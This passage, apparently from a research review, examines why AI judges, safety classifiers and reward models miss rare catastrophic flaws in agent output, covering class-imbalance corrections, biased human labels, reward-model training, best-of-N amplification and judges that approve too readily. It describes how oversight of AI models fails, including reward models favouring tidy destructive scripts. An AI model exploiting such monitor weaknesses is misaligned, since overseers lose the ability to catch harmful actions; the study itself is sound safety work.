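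One of the data sets that motivated SMOTE came from mammography. A decision tree scored about 97% accuracy on it, slightly less than the 97.68% from always predicting the more common class. SMOTE creates new examples of the rare class by interpolating between existing ones. This suits mammography data, because a point halfway between two sets of measurements could at least plausibly come from a real patient. It is much less clear how to interpolate between actions such as deleting a database and overwriting a backup.

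Class weights multiply the loss on each rare example, by 999 in the case of the agent commands, without changing the data. On average this has the same effect as including 999 copies of the example, and Buda and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent. Logit adjustment can also be applied in the loss. During training, the developer adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score, then leaves it out in deployment. The added term accounts for the base rate, so the network's own score has to capture only the evidence.

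All of these methods remove the base rate from the score, at least roughly, and can stop the common class from dominating early training. But none of them adds new real examples. Undersampling even discards real examples of harmless items, which the classifier needs to avoid false alarms.

Resampling and class weights can also make a classifier's probabilities less accurate. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared these methods on five public data sets, using two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.052 with none of these methods, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Fitting a simple correction curve on held-out data cut SMOTE's gap to 0.021. The base-rate formula could correct the probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's invented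 examples change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is.

Undersampling did worst on a data set with only 34 rare examples, where the gap rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set that undersampling left, because another balanced set of the same size did just as badly. But both sets were small and balanced, so the comparison can't show which property caused the gap. A classifier that has learned almost nothing from balanced data will give most items a probability near 50%, which is far too high when only 1.4% of them are targets.

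### Is it only the threshold?

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem remains once a classifier has a sensible cut-off. One view, which goes back at least to Charles Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning, is that developers should train on the data without rebalancing it, then set the cut-off according to how bad each kind of error is.

*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) makes a strong case for this view. The researchers trained logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant in 3,369 premenopausal women, about 20% of whom had cancer. With a cut-off of 50% predicted risk, the uncorrected model found only 31% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the benign tumours. Rebalancing the training data had much the same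 effect as moving the cut-off to 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training set. With either change, the models found 69% to 75% of the cancers and correctly classified 74% to 78% of the benign tumours. AUC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout.

Their simulations included data in which only 1% of cases were positive. The uncorrected model typically found none of them at a 50% cut-off, yet it ranked cases at least as well as the rebalanced models did. Rebalancing also made the predicted risks far too high. Correcting their average meant lowering the log-odds by a constant of at least 4.5 in the typical run. The base-rate term for 1% is −4.6, so most of the overestimate came from removing that term. The shift couldn't fix the overly extreme probabilities that SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, plain oversampling produced, or the lower AUC that undersampling often caused.

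However, logistic regression on a few ready-made measurements doesn't learn its own features, so imbalance can't damage feature learning. The simulated training sets also had at least 25 positive cases on average, and the simulated outcomes followed the same kind of formula that the model was fitting. Imbalance was therefore unlikely to do more than shift the threshold.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the result to more flexible models in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained medical risk models, including boosted trees, random forests and a neural network, on ten data sets covering 605,842 patients, with outcome frequencies from 1.85% to 35%. Rebalancing lowered AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 on average and made the probabilities less accurate. Liu, however, found a small gain with SMOTE, which raised average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867.

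The much larger gains in older papers are probably partly due to how researchers tested the methods. Intharah and colleagues found that, in papers by the inventors of new SMOTE variants, the variants beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner. Independent studies found that the gains shrink when researchers use a strong model and tune the cut-off. An estimated 37% of applications rebalanced the whole data set before splitting it into training and test sets, which can put near-copies of training examples in the test set. All of this evidence concerns tables of measurements.

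#### Evidence of damage to learning

The evidence that training is responsible comes from networks that learn their own features from raw images. Buda and colleagues started with 1,000 image classes of 1,000 pictures each, and cut 900 of the classes to ten pictures each. On a test with equal numbers of pictures from every class, average AUC fell from 99 to 90 on a 100-point scale. Moving the cut-off can't change AUC, so the network must have become worse at telling the classes apart.

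But the smaller training set had only about a tenth of the original images, so the drop reflects both imbalance and a shortage of examples. On two simpler image sets, copying the rare examples recovered some of the lost AUC without adding any information, so shortage can't explain that part of the loss. On the set with 1,000 classes, copying lowered AUC slightly, to about 88.

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) proposed that imbalanced training data can damage a classifier in a way they called minority collapse. The last layer of a network holds one list of weights for each class, and the network scores an item for each class by how well the item's features match that class's list. Fang and colleagues analysed a simplified network with several rare classes. As the imbalance grew, the lists for the rare classes became more similar, and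 beyond a certain ratio they were identical. For any input, the network then gave all the rare classes the same probability. Experiments with real image networks showed the same collapse.

This would make it hard for a classifier to distinguish a data leak from a deleted database if both were rare in training. It doesn't directly explain why a classifier would label either one harmless, because the rare classes merge with one another and not with the common ones.

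In another experiment, closer to the problem of missed flaws, Fang and colleagues gave a network five or six examples of each rare class, and either the same number or 1,000 times as many examples of each common class. With the larger number of common examples, the network was less accurate on new examples of the rare classes, although it had trained on just as many rare examples. The ratio itself may have damaged learning, but many of the errors were rare items assigned to common classes, which an uncorrected base rate would also produce. A thousandfold ratio sets each rare class 6.9 log-odds behind each common class, and Fang and colleagues counted only the network's top choice.

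Oversampling helped by very different amounts in these experiments. At the same thousandfold ratio, one network's accuracy on rare classes rose from 15% to 41% and another's only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Copying the rare examples until the classes were equal in size never gave the best result. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) cautions that nobody has yet found a direct link between this kind of geometric pattern and performance on new data.

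#### A test without training

A recent experiment removes the effect of gradients. In *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification*, McDowell, Stromberg and Sankar (2026) used TabPFN-2.5, a network that classifies tables of data by reading labelled examples in its input. Its weights don't change as it does this, so common examples can't dominate its training on the task. They gave it between 100 and 1,000 labelled examples from each of 11 data sets, with 5% to 30% of them from the rarer class, and tested it on equal numbers from both classes. The table shows the average results.

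| Correction | Average accuracy over the two classes | Accuracy on the worse class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 44.6% |
| Cut-off moved to the rare class's share | 79.3% | 72.9% |
| Common examples removed | 77.9% | 73.7% |
| Rare examples copied | 62.1% | 25.9% |
| Synthetic rare examples added | 69.1% | 40.7% |

The uncorrected model missed many rare items, so a network can pick up a base rate from its input without any training on the task. Moving the cut-off fixed most of this. Copying rare examples, the best method in the image experiments, was the worst here, apparently because the model overfitted the copies.

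McDowell and colleagues also found that AUC fell significantly as imbalance increased, so the cut-off wasn't the only problem. But they kept the total number of examples fixed, so greater imbalance also meant fewer rare examples. In the case they plot, the model had 25 examples, so only two or three would have been rare when the rare class made up 10%. Removing common examples barely reduced average accuracy, which suggests that the model mainly lacked rare ones.

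Both sides can be right, because they mostly studied different situations. The threshold explains nearly everything when a model receives useful measurements and at least a few dozen rare examples. It is not the only problem when a network has to learn its own features and has seen only five or ten examples of a class. According to *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026), no general theory yet predicts where the first situation ends and the second begins.

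Developers of a classifier that checks AI output may have only a handful of real disasters to train it on, but they often start from a language model that has already learned a great deal from other text. Buda and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so their results may overstate how much imbalanced training data would harm such a classifier. But moving the cut-off won't help it recognise a kind of disaster that neither its training examples nor the language model's earlier training prepared it for.

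### Large models on rare anatomy and rare diseases

In medicine, large models have done much worse on rare types than on common ones, which suggests that their general training did not teach them enough about the rare ones.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, December 2025) tested 25 models that can read images on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants, such as extra fingers, two kidneys fused into one, or a heart on the right side of the body. The questions were simple, such as how many fingers a hand has. The models averaged 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on the variants. The ten models in the main comparison, which included the strongest, averaged 73% and 34%. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%.

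Half of the images in the test were variants, so low prevalence in the test can't explain the misses. Most of the models' errors matched the textbook. When a patient had one fused kidney, the models answered that there were two separate kidneys 96% of the time. Warning them that the anatomy might be unusual raised the scores of most models by 4 to 14 points. Reasoning for longer made little difference, and neither did size. In one family, accuracy on the variants was 25.0% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 25.9% for one with 235 billion. (The leading models in the test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.)

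A model that ignored the image and always gave the textbook answer would score close to 100% on typical anatomy and close to zero on the variants, so the gap alone doesn't show how much worse the models are at detecting rare anatomy. They could be failing to detect the sixth finger, or detecting it but requiring too much evidence to report it. Mayer and colleagues asked two models to draw a box around each structure before counting, and the gap remained, which suggests that at least some of the failure is in finding the structures. The rare images may also have been a little harder, but the students lost only eight points on them, so difficulty can't account for much of the models' 43-point drop.

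Rare diseases show a similar but more complicated pattern. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (August 2026) gave language models the recorded symptoms and signs of 2,000 patients, asked for a ranked list of diagnoses, and compared results for diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 with results for rarer ones. Seven of the eight small models ranked the right disease first in 33% to 41% of the more common cases, and the eighth did so in 7%. None exceeded 4.6% on the rarer diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 49.5% on the more common diseases and 22.4% on the rarer ones when allowed to reason. The 22.4% excludes 90 harder-than-average cases for which it returned no answer.

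Some of that fall is due to the fame of one disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. The more common group had 1,167 cases in the full collection but only 81 diseases, and this one made up more than a third of the cases. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy in the common group dropped from about 40% to about 10%. The gap between the groups shrank from a factor of roughly 9–25 to a factor of 2–6.

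Fame is a complicated confounder here because it is partly the cause that the class-imbalance explanation proposes, which is how often a disease appears in a model's training text. That frequency can differ a lot from how many people have the disease. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Haichao Chen and others that found performance did not decline as diseases became rarer, but was linked to how often medical papers mention them. But famous diseases may also have clearer signs and better descriptions, which would make them easier to diagnose even if a model had read about every disease equally often.

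Jiang and colleagues couldn't count mentions in the models' training data, so they used the number of patients with each disease in their collection as a stand-in. When they compared only diseases with the same number of patients, 95% of the per-disease gap remained. This is weak evidence, because the stand-in is rough and a second, more closely matched comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases.

They also checked whether the rarer diseases were harder to diagnose. A program with no language model, which matches a patient's findings against published disease profiles, got 31.4% of the more common cases right and 25.6% of the rarer ones. Some of those profiles drew on reports about the same patients, and a much stricter control for this overlap lowered the scores to 6.1% and 5.2%. With either control, the program's accuracy dropped far less on the rarer cases than the small models' did, so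 those cases probably weren't much harder for a system that had access to the profiles. However, the program's true accuracy remains very uncertain.

An older experiment, in *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), controlled difficulty more tightly by giving GPT-4 pairs of tasks that were equally complex but not equally common on the internet. GPT-4 translated sentences into the most common form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, with 42% accuracy, but into an equally simple form that few people use with only 23%. It also did worse when the correct answer was unlikely text. It decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the hidden message was a natural sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

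GPT-4 is long out of date, and a word game is very different from a safety review, but the same design would work for testing AI judges. Researchers could plant pairs of flaws that do equal damage and are equally visible in the code, with one flaw that programmers often discuss and one they rarely write about. Without this matching, a judge that misses unusual flaws may be missing them only because they are subtle.

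## How human labels and reward models can pass the problem on

Many classifiers learn from human labels, so the low-prevalence effect can reach an AI evaluator indirectly. If labellers miss rare flaws, they mark them as harmless in the training data, and a network that fits the data well will pass them too. Collecting more examples won't solve this if labellers keep missing the same share of flaws.

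*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) traced missed rare cases from individual labellers to crowds and then to the networks trained on the crowds' labels. The task throughout was to decide whether a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, which the instructions described as cancerous.

### When voting makes misses worse

They first reanalysed laboratory data that Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues published in 2021. In the more extreme of two experiments, 57 undergraduates judged cells in blocks of 80. Blasts made up half the cells in some blocks, and in the others they made up 10% for one group of students and 90% for the other. The students were told the share before each block and got no feedback after the practice rounds. The miss rate rose as blasts became rarer, averaging 51.1% at 10% prevalence. This fits the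 idea that merely expecting targets to be rare makes people stricter about reporting them.

Labelling companies often ask several people about each item and take the majority answer. Epping and colleagues found that taking the majority of seven randomly chosen judgments per cell reduced errors in most conditions. But when only 10% of the cells were blasts, the majority missed more blasts than a single student did, and larger crowds did worse than smaller ones.

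A crowd of three shows why. Suppose each voter independently recognises a blast with probability p. The majority is right if all three voters are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

chance that the majority finds the blast = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The majority's miss rate is higher than each voter's miss rate, p, only if p is above one half. If each voter misses 20% of blasts, the majority misses about 10%, but if each misses 51.1%, the majority misses about 51.7%.

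That is a tiny increase, but the average doesn't show differences between cells. By the same formula, if only 30% of people recognise a particular blast, three voters will miss it 78% of the time, compared with 70% for one person. Voting can therefore make the least obvious flaws harder to catch even when the average labeller finds most flaws.

### From labellers to a trained network

The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. Each of the 290 participants judged at least 200 cells. Two-thirds of the images were ones that needed labels, and 20% of these were blasts in every condition. The rest had known answers, and participants received feedback on them and won prizes according to how well they did on them. Epping and colleagues made 20% of these feedback images blasts for some participants and 50% for others.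 (The extra blasts also raised the overall share that people saw, from 20% to 30%, so the experiment didn't change feedback alone.)

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback, individuals missed roughly 35–40% of the blasts among the images that needed labels and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the normal cells. When the feedback was balanced, they missed fewer blasts but wrongly flagged more normal cells. Crowds of nine showed the same shift.

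Half of the participants answered yes or no, and the others estimated the probability that the cell was a blast. With 20% feedback, crowds that voted yes or no missed 28% of blasts. Crowds whose estimates were averaged missed far fewer, because someone who thinks a blast is 45% likely would vote "no", but their estimate still counts partly toward a blast.

Epping and colleagues then trained image-recognition networks on each set of crowd labels and compared their answers on new images with the correct ones. One set of labels missed 28% of blasts, and the networks trained on it missed 24%. Networks trained on labels from the balanced-feedback groups missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, as their labellers had. All the networks learned from the same pool of images, 20% of them blasts, so the labels can explain the difference but the class imbalance in the images can't.

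The small improvement from 28% to 24% suggests that networks don't reproduce every labelling error, plausibly because scattered mistakes partly cancel out during training. If so, training would do less to correct a mistake that most labellers make about the same recognisable kind of flaw.

The experiment covered only one task, and its 20% prevalence is high compared with most screening. It is still good evidence that labellers' misses can carry over to a network, but the effect could be much larger or smaller for catastrophic flaws in AI output.

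### Correcting the crowd's estimates

Epping and colleagues also tried to remove the remaining bias after the labelling was done. They adjusted each probability estimate p to a new value f using

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

The values of α and β come from fitting the formula to the images with known answers. If α is 1, the formula only shifts the log-odds by β, as the correction for a different base rate does. An α above 1 makes estimates more extreme, and one below 1 pulls them towards 50%.

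Adjusting each person's estimates separately increased misses. In the 20% feedback group, the individual miss rate rose to 58%, while false alarms fell to about 3%. This makes sense if the adjustment worked. When four-fifths of cells are normal, someone with weak evidence should rarely think a cell is more likely than not to be a blast. But nine people with separate evidence together know more than any one of them, so the average of their cautious estimates is too cautious. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with an average estimate between 29% and 43% were blasts.

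A second adjustment, to the crowd's averages, corrected this. The crowd then missed about 9% of blasts with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and networks trained on these labels had the lowest miss rate of any in the 20% feedback group.

This method requires labellers to give probabilities, and the developer needs enough items with known answers to fit the formula. Epping and colleagues had 116 different blasts, whereas a developer may have only a few real disasters. The crowd adjustment also produced more false alarms than the other methods did with 20% feedback. That hardly matters at 20% prevalence, but if one item in 10,000 were flawed, the same error rates would mean about 330 false alarms for every flaw found. The networks' probabilities were also less accurate than the labels they learned from, so a developer might need to recalibrate the network as well.

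### Labelling errors that have other causes

Labellers may miss flaws because they lack specialist knowledge, as well as because the flaws are rare. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 OpenAI study, language models caught far more of the bugs inserted into code than did contractors typical of those who worked on ChatGPT. The study reports that the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task, but that some lacked the specialist knowledge it required. They would presumably miss those bugs however common they were.

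Labellers increasingly check AI suggestions instead of labelling from scratch, which could make them complacent if the first few suggestions are good. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures supposedly extracted by AI from companies' emissions tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. But three suggestions are very few, and four of the next seven were wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how well people check after hundreds of correct suggestions.

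The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those they had to check against the definitions in the instructions. They also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct figure, which suggests that labellers flag less when flagging is more work.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard training method for reward models. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training reduces the average of this loss:

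loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The table shows the loss for a single pair and how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart during training.

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Loss | Strength of push |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

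When a reward model is trained on pairs of responses, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss. Its scores therefore don't absorb a base rate as an ordinary classifier's do, and it has no cut-off to correct. But the loss depends only on the scores, and the gradient from one pair with respect to either score never exceeds 1 in size. Unless the developer adds a weight for severity, a pair in which the rejected response deletes a database counts no more than a pair in which it contains a clumsy sentence.

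Suppose that in 50 of 100,000 comparisons, the correct choice depends on noticing a catastrophic flaw in one response, and a reward model gets 80% of all comparisons right, including those 50. If it got all 50 wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, to 79.95%. Even if it scored each flawed response five points above the safe one, those errors would add only about 0.0025 to the average loss. A random test of 2,000 comparisons would include one of the 50 on average, and about 37% of such tests would include none.

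Because there is so little to gain from those 50 pairs, training will mostly improve the model's predictions on the other 99,950. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to rely on surface cues because they predicted which response people had chosen. If a destructive script is tidier than a safe one, a model that relies on such cues could score the destructive script higher.

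Mislabelled comparisons can do more direct damage. The score difference that minimises the loss is the log-odds that labellers prefer the safe response. Suppose the flawed response looks better to anyone who doesn't notice the flaw. If labellers miss the flaw 28% of the time, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.72 / 0.28), or about 0.94 in favour of the safe response. If they miss it 51% of the time, the difference falls just below zero, and a reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would slightly prefer the flawed response. Adding more comparisons with the same miss rate would only make the model more reliable at reproducing that preference. (These miss rates come from the blood-cell studies, and people who compare AI outputs may do much better or worse.)

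Comparisons may be less vulnerable to the low-prevalence effect than yes-or-no labels. Rarity mostly affects people's criterion, the threshold at which they call something suspicious. In signal detection theory, a person who only has to say which of two items is more suspicious doesn't need a criterion. But preference labellers usually choose the better response overall, so they still have to decide whether a faint suspicion outweighs an obvious advantage. They can also still stop reading before they reach the flaw.

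### How selection can make a rare error common

Choosing between outputs by their scores can turn a rare scoring error into a frequent failure. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a catastrophic flaw, and flawed responses always score highest. The system then returns a flawed response whenever at least one of the N is flawed:

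chance of returning a flawed response = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N

With N = 100, that is about 1%, or 100 times the original rate. With N = 1,000 it is 9.5%, and with N = 10,000 it is 63%.

This is the worst case. If flawed responses were scattered at random through the top 1% of scores, the best of 100 would be flawed about 0.6% of the time. If they scored no differently from other responses, the rate would stay at 0.01%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit of the same form. If two reward models differ only in the quality of their top-scoring fraction δ of responses, the average quality of their best-of-N choices can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the range from worst to best.

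Average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model will perform when it is used to pick the best of many samples. With 64 samples, nearly half of the chosen responses come from the top 1% of scores.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how a reward model can be right on average and wrong at the top. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses both follow normal curves. If incorrect responses have a lower average score but a wider spread, the very highest scores eventually belong to them. Taking more samples then helps at first and later does harm. The two groups' top scores draw level at roughly

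N = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

This happens at about 7 samples if the averages are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, and at about 3,000 if the averages are 2 apart. The approximation ignores how common each kind of response is, so it would greatly underestimate the number of samples for a very rare flaw. Yano and colleagues also scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, and found that incorrect responses often did have more widely spread scores.

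The worst failures seem concentrated in certain tasks. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than the average response, and all six involved the same set of coding problems. With one reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 responses was correct 5.9 percentage points less often than the highest-scoring of 2. With three others, the highest-scoring of 32 was 7.6 to 17.1 points worse than a response chosen at random.

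Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a measure that looked only at the top scores at predicting where limiting N would help, so standard tests do give some warning. But the errors here were ordinary wrong answers, and a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear in only about 0.3% of groups of 32.

#### Training on the scores

When developers train a language model on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal curve. For example, a language model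 could raise its average reward by 10 points if one response in 1,000 scored 10,000 points too high. The penalty might be small because the other responses could stay the same, and the true quality of the model's output need not improve.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed not to have this problem. One model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model roughly followed a normal curve, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found only modest gains. This is some reassurance about extreme scores, but a sample of 16,000 would contain only one or two examples of a one-in-10,000 flaw. A flawed response can also be chosen without an extreme score, as long as it scores higher than the alternatives.

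There is also reason to expect training to amplify rare errors less than best-of-N sampling does. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) studied policy-gradient training, the usual way of training a language model on rewards. The direct push on an output is proportional to the probability that the model already produces it, so an output with a probability of one in 10,000 gets very little push, even if its reward is far too high. They proved that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs hardly change the result of training.

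The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt, and the probability below which an error counts as harmless shrinks exponentially during training. Training on one output also affects similar ones, so rewarding a common shortcut, such as skipping a confirmation step, could make a rare and disastrous version of it more likely too.

### What reward-model tests measure

Reward-model benchmarks usually use a fixed mix of good and bad responses. For most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so three-quarters of the responses are bad. Many leading models score above 90% on the 450 safety prompts, where the right response is often a refusal. These models can evidently recognise many familiar harms when bad responses are common.

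Other safety tests have found serious weaknesses without making flaws rare. In *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests judgments of an agent's individual steps, GPT-4o scored 39.2% on safety and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.4%, though both models are now long out of date. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested whether reward models stay reliable when their inputs are altered, and found high risks on safety questions in nearly all of them.

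In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether evaluators miss a flaw in otherwise good work. They inserted a harmful or false passage into responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and a harmless equivalent at the same point in a matching response. GPT-4o generally became less accurate as responses got longer, and did worst when the error was in the middle. A reward model that outputs only a score was less affected by length, but did better when the error was near the end. The study tested the effect of dilution but not of prevalence, because every pair contained a bad passage.

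A few researchers have looked at severity. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compared the standard loss with one that uses graded preferences, such as "slightly better" and "much better". The graded version made 282 ranking errors instead of 433, and the average gap between the wrongly ordered scores fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Part of that drop could come from a narrower range of scores, and a large gap indicates a confident mistake, not necessarily a dangerous one. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tested severity of harm more directly, by measuring whether models could rank responses by how badly they broke a set of rules. Training on examples with graded severity accounted for most of the improvement, though the main test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs.

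*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of rarity. One group's preferences supplied ten times as much training data as the others', which biased the learned reward and made the systems trained on it perform worse. But the imbalance made certain kinds of users rare, and their preferences weren't about catastrophic flaws.

A small amount of bad preference data can also have wide effects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model further on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one subject reversed its preferences in seven other subjects. The extra training set contained only those comparisons, so the result doesn't show what 50 bad labels would do among 100,000 good ones.

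None of these tests varies how common severe flaws are while keeping the flaws themselves the same. Doing so at test time would not change the scores of a reward model that scores each response separately, because, like a judge that starts afresh on every call, it has no record of earlier responses. Rarity can affect such a reward model only through its training data and the people who labelled that data. A language model that compares several responses in one prompt could behave differently.

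Researchers could study both routes by training several reward models on the same 50 comparisons in which a severe flaw should decide the label, mixed with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 ordinary ones, and testing each model on new flaws of the same kind. Repeating the experiment with some of the 50 labels reversed would show how much of the damage comes from labellers missing flaws and how much from the flaws being rare.

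## The case that judges miss flaws for reasons other than rarity

In some tests, AI judges have missed most of the errors even though most of the items contained one, so a shortage of errors in the test can't explain the misses. The errors may be hard to recognise, or the judge may be inclined to approve whatever it sees. The instructions and software around a judge can also keep it from seeing a flaw, or keep its finding from having any effect.

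### Flaws that are hard to recognise

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, asked twelve language models whether responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 contained errors. The responses came from three tasks: writing a maths problem that met a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, and deciding whether a question had an answer. Experts found errors in about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2's.

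A January 2024 version of GPT-4 found 60% of the errors in GPT-4's maths problems, but only 12% of those in its claim checks and 13% of those in its decisions about questions. Human experts found 82% to 96% of the errors in a smaller sample, so people could recognise most of them. Llama 2 found 83% of the errors in the claim checks, but only because it flagged nearly everything. About 62% of the responses it flagged were wrong, the same share as in the whole set.

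Later models do much better on some tests of this kind. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,860 steps in AI solutions to olympiad-level maths problems. The experts marked 42% of the steps wrong, including any that relied on an earlier mistake. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it found about 14% of the wrong steps and accepted 98% of the right ones. GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong steps, was 86.5%.

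Some mistakes that weaker judges missed looked like sound mathematics. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a result held generally but proved it for only one input, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step. Pandit and colleagues also found that judges caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, more easily than those of the other two. If the same is true of coding agents, a more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder to find.

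*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) separates easy flaws from hard ones. All fourteen model configurations found at least 93% of the easy faulty citations but only 52% to 83% of the hard ones. Each model had the same prompt for both kinds, so a general reluctance to flag things can't explain the gap by itself. Reasoning helped with the hard ones. GPT-5.4 found 64% of them without reasoning and 82% with it, while its false-alarm rate stayed at about 14%, so its sensitivity (d') rose from about 1.4 to 2.0.

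A test on AI research agents more closely resembles reviewing a coding agent. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took records of agents' work and made a copy of each with one added error, such as a misread search result or an unsupported claim in the final report. Judges scored the original and the copy separately, and succeeded if they gave the original a higher score. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 37% of the pairs with a reasoning error, 51% of those with a tool-use error and 38% of those with an error in the report. No model exceeded 55% in any of these categories.

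These results make the judges look worse than they are, because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 may have detected the error but rated it too minor to lower the score. The length of the records also caused some of the difficulty, since GPT-5.4 did better when it scored individual steps. But every pair contained a flawed version, so the rarity of flaws in the test can't explain the failures.

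### Judges inclined to approve

A judge can also miss flaws it is able to recognise if its threshold for flagging them is too high. In the citation test, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 46% of the hard faulty citations, and GPT-5.4 without reasoning missed 36%. But Opus raised false alarms on only 5% of the sound citations, compared with 15% for GPT-5.4. Opus was therefore better at telling faulty citations from sound ones (a d' of about 1.7, against 1.4), even though it missed more of the faulty ones.

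The same pattern shows up more clearly in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to check 888 AI-written, university-level mathematical proofs that experts had marked as valid or invalid. The table shows four of the eleven models tested. The third column counts a rejection only if the model also gave a sound explanation of what was wrong. The d' values are calculated from the second and fourth columns, assuming that the evidence for valid and invalid proofs is equally spread.

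| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a sound explanation | Valid proofs accepted | Implied d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 78.1% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 94.0% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 96.4% | 1.5 |

Opus 4.8 missed more than twice as many invalid proofs as GPT-5.5, mostly because it approved proofs more readily. By this measure, it was no worse at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. If it had been strict enough to reject 21% of the valid proofs, as GPT-5.5 did, it would have rejected about 75% of the invalid ones.

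Difficulty still matters. With a d' of 1.5, even a judge that set its criterion halfway between the average valid and the average invalid proof would miss about 23% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues also deliberately made the test harder by removing proofs that were easy to judge. That probably lowered every model's d' and may have made the models look more alike than they are.

Some of the proofs counted as false alarms may have contained real errors. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a manual review of proofs from a different data set that were labelled correct but rejected by AI judges. When the judge was GPT-5-mini or a stronger model, most of the rejected proofs contained a serious error. If the same is true here, GPT-5.5 is better at finding errors than its d' suggests, and the gap between it and Opus isn't only a difference in criterion.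 Mislabelling is probably less of a problem in the newer test, because Kong and colleagues had experts analyse each proof from start to finish.

#### Fourteen judges that rarely said no

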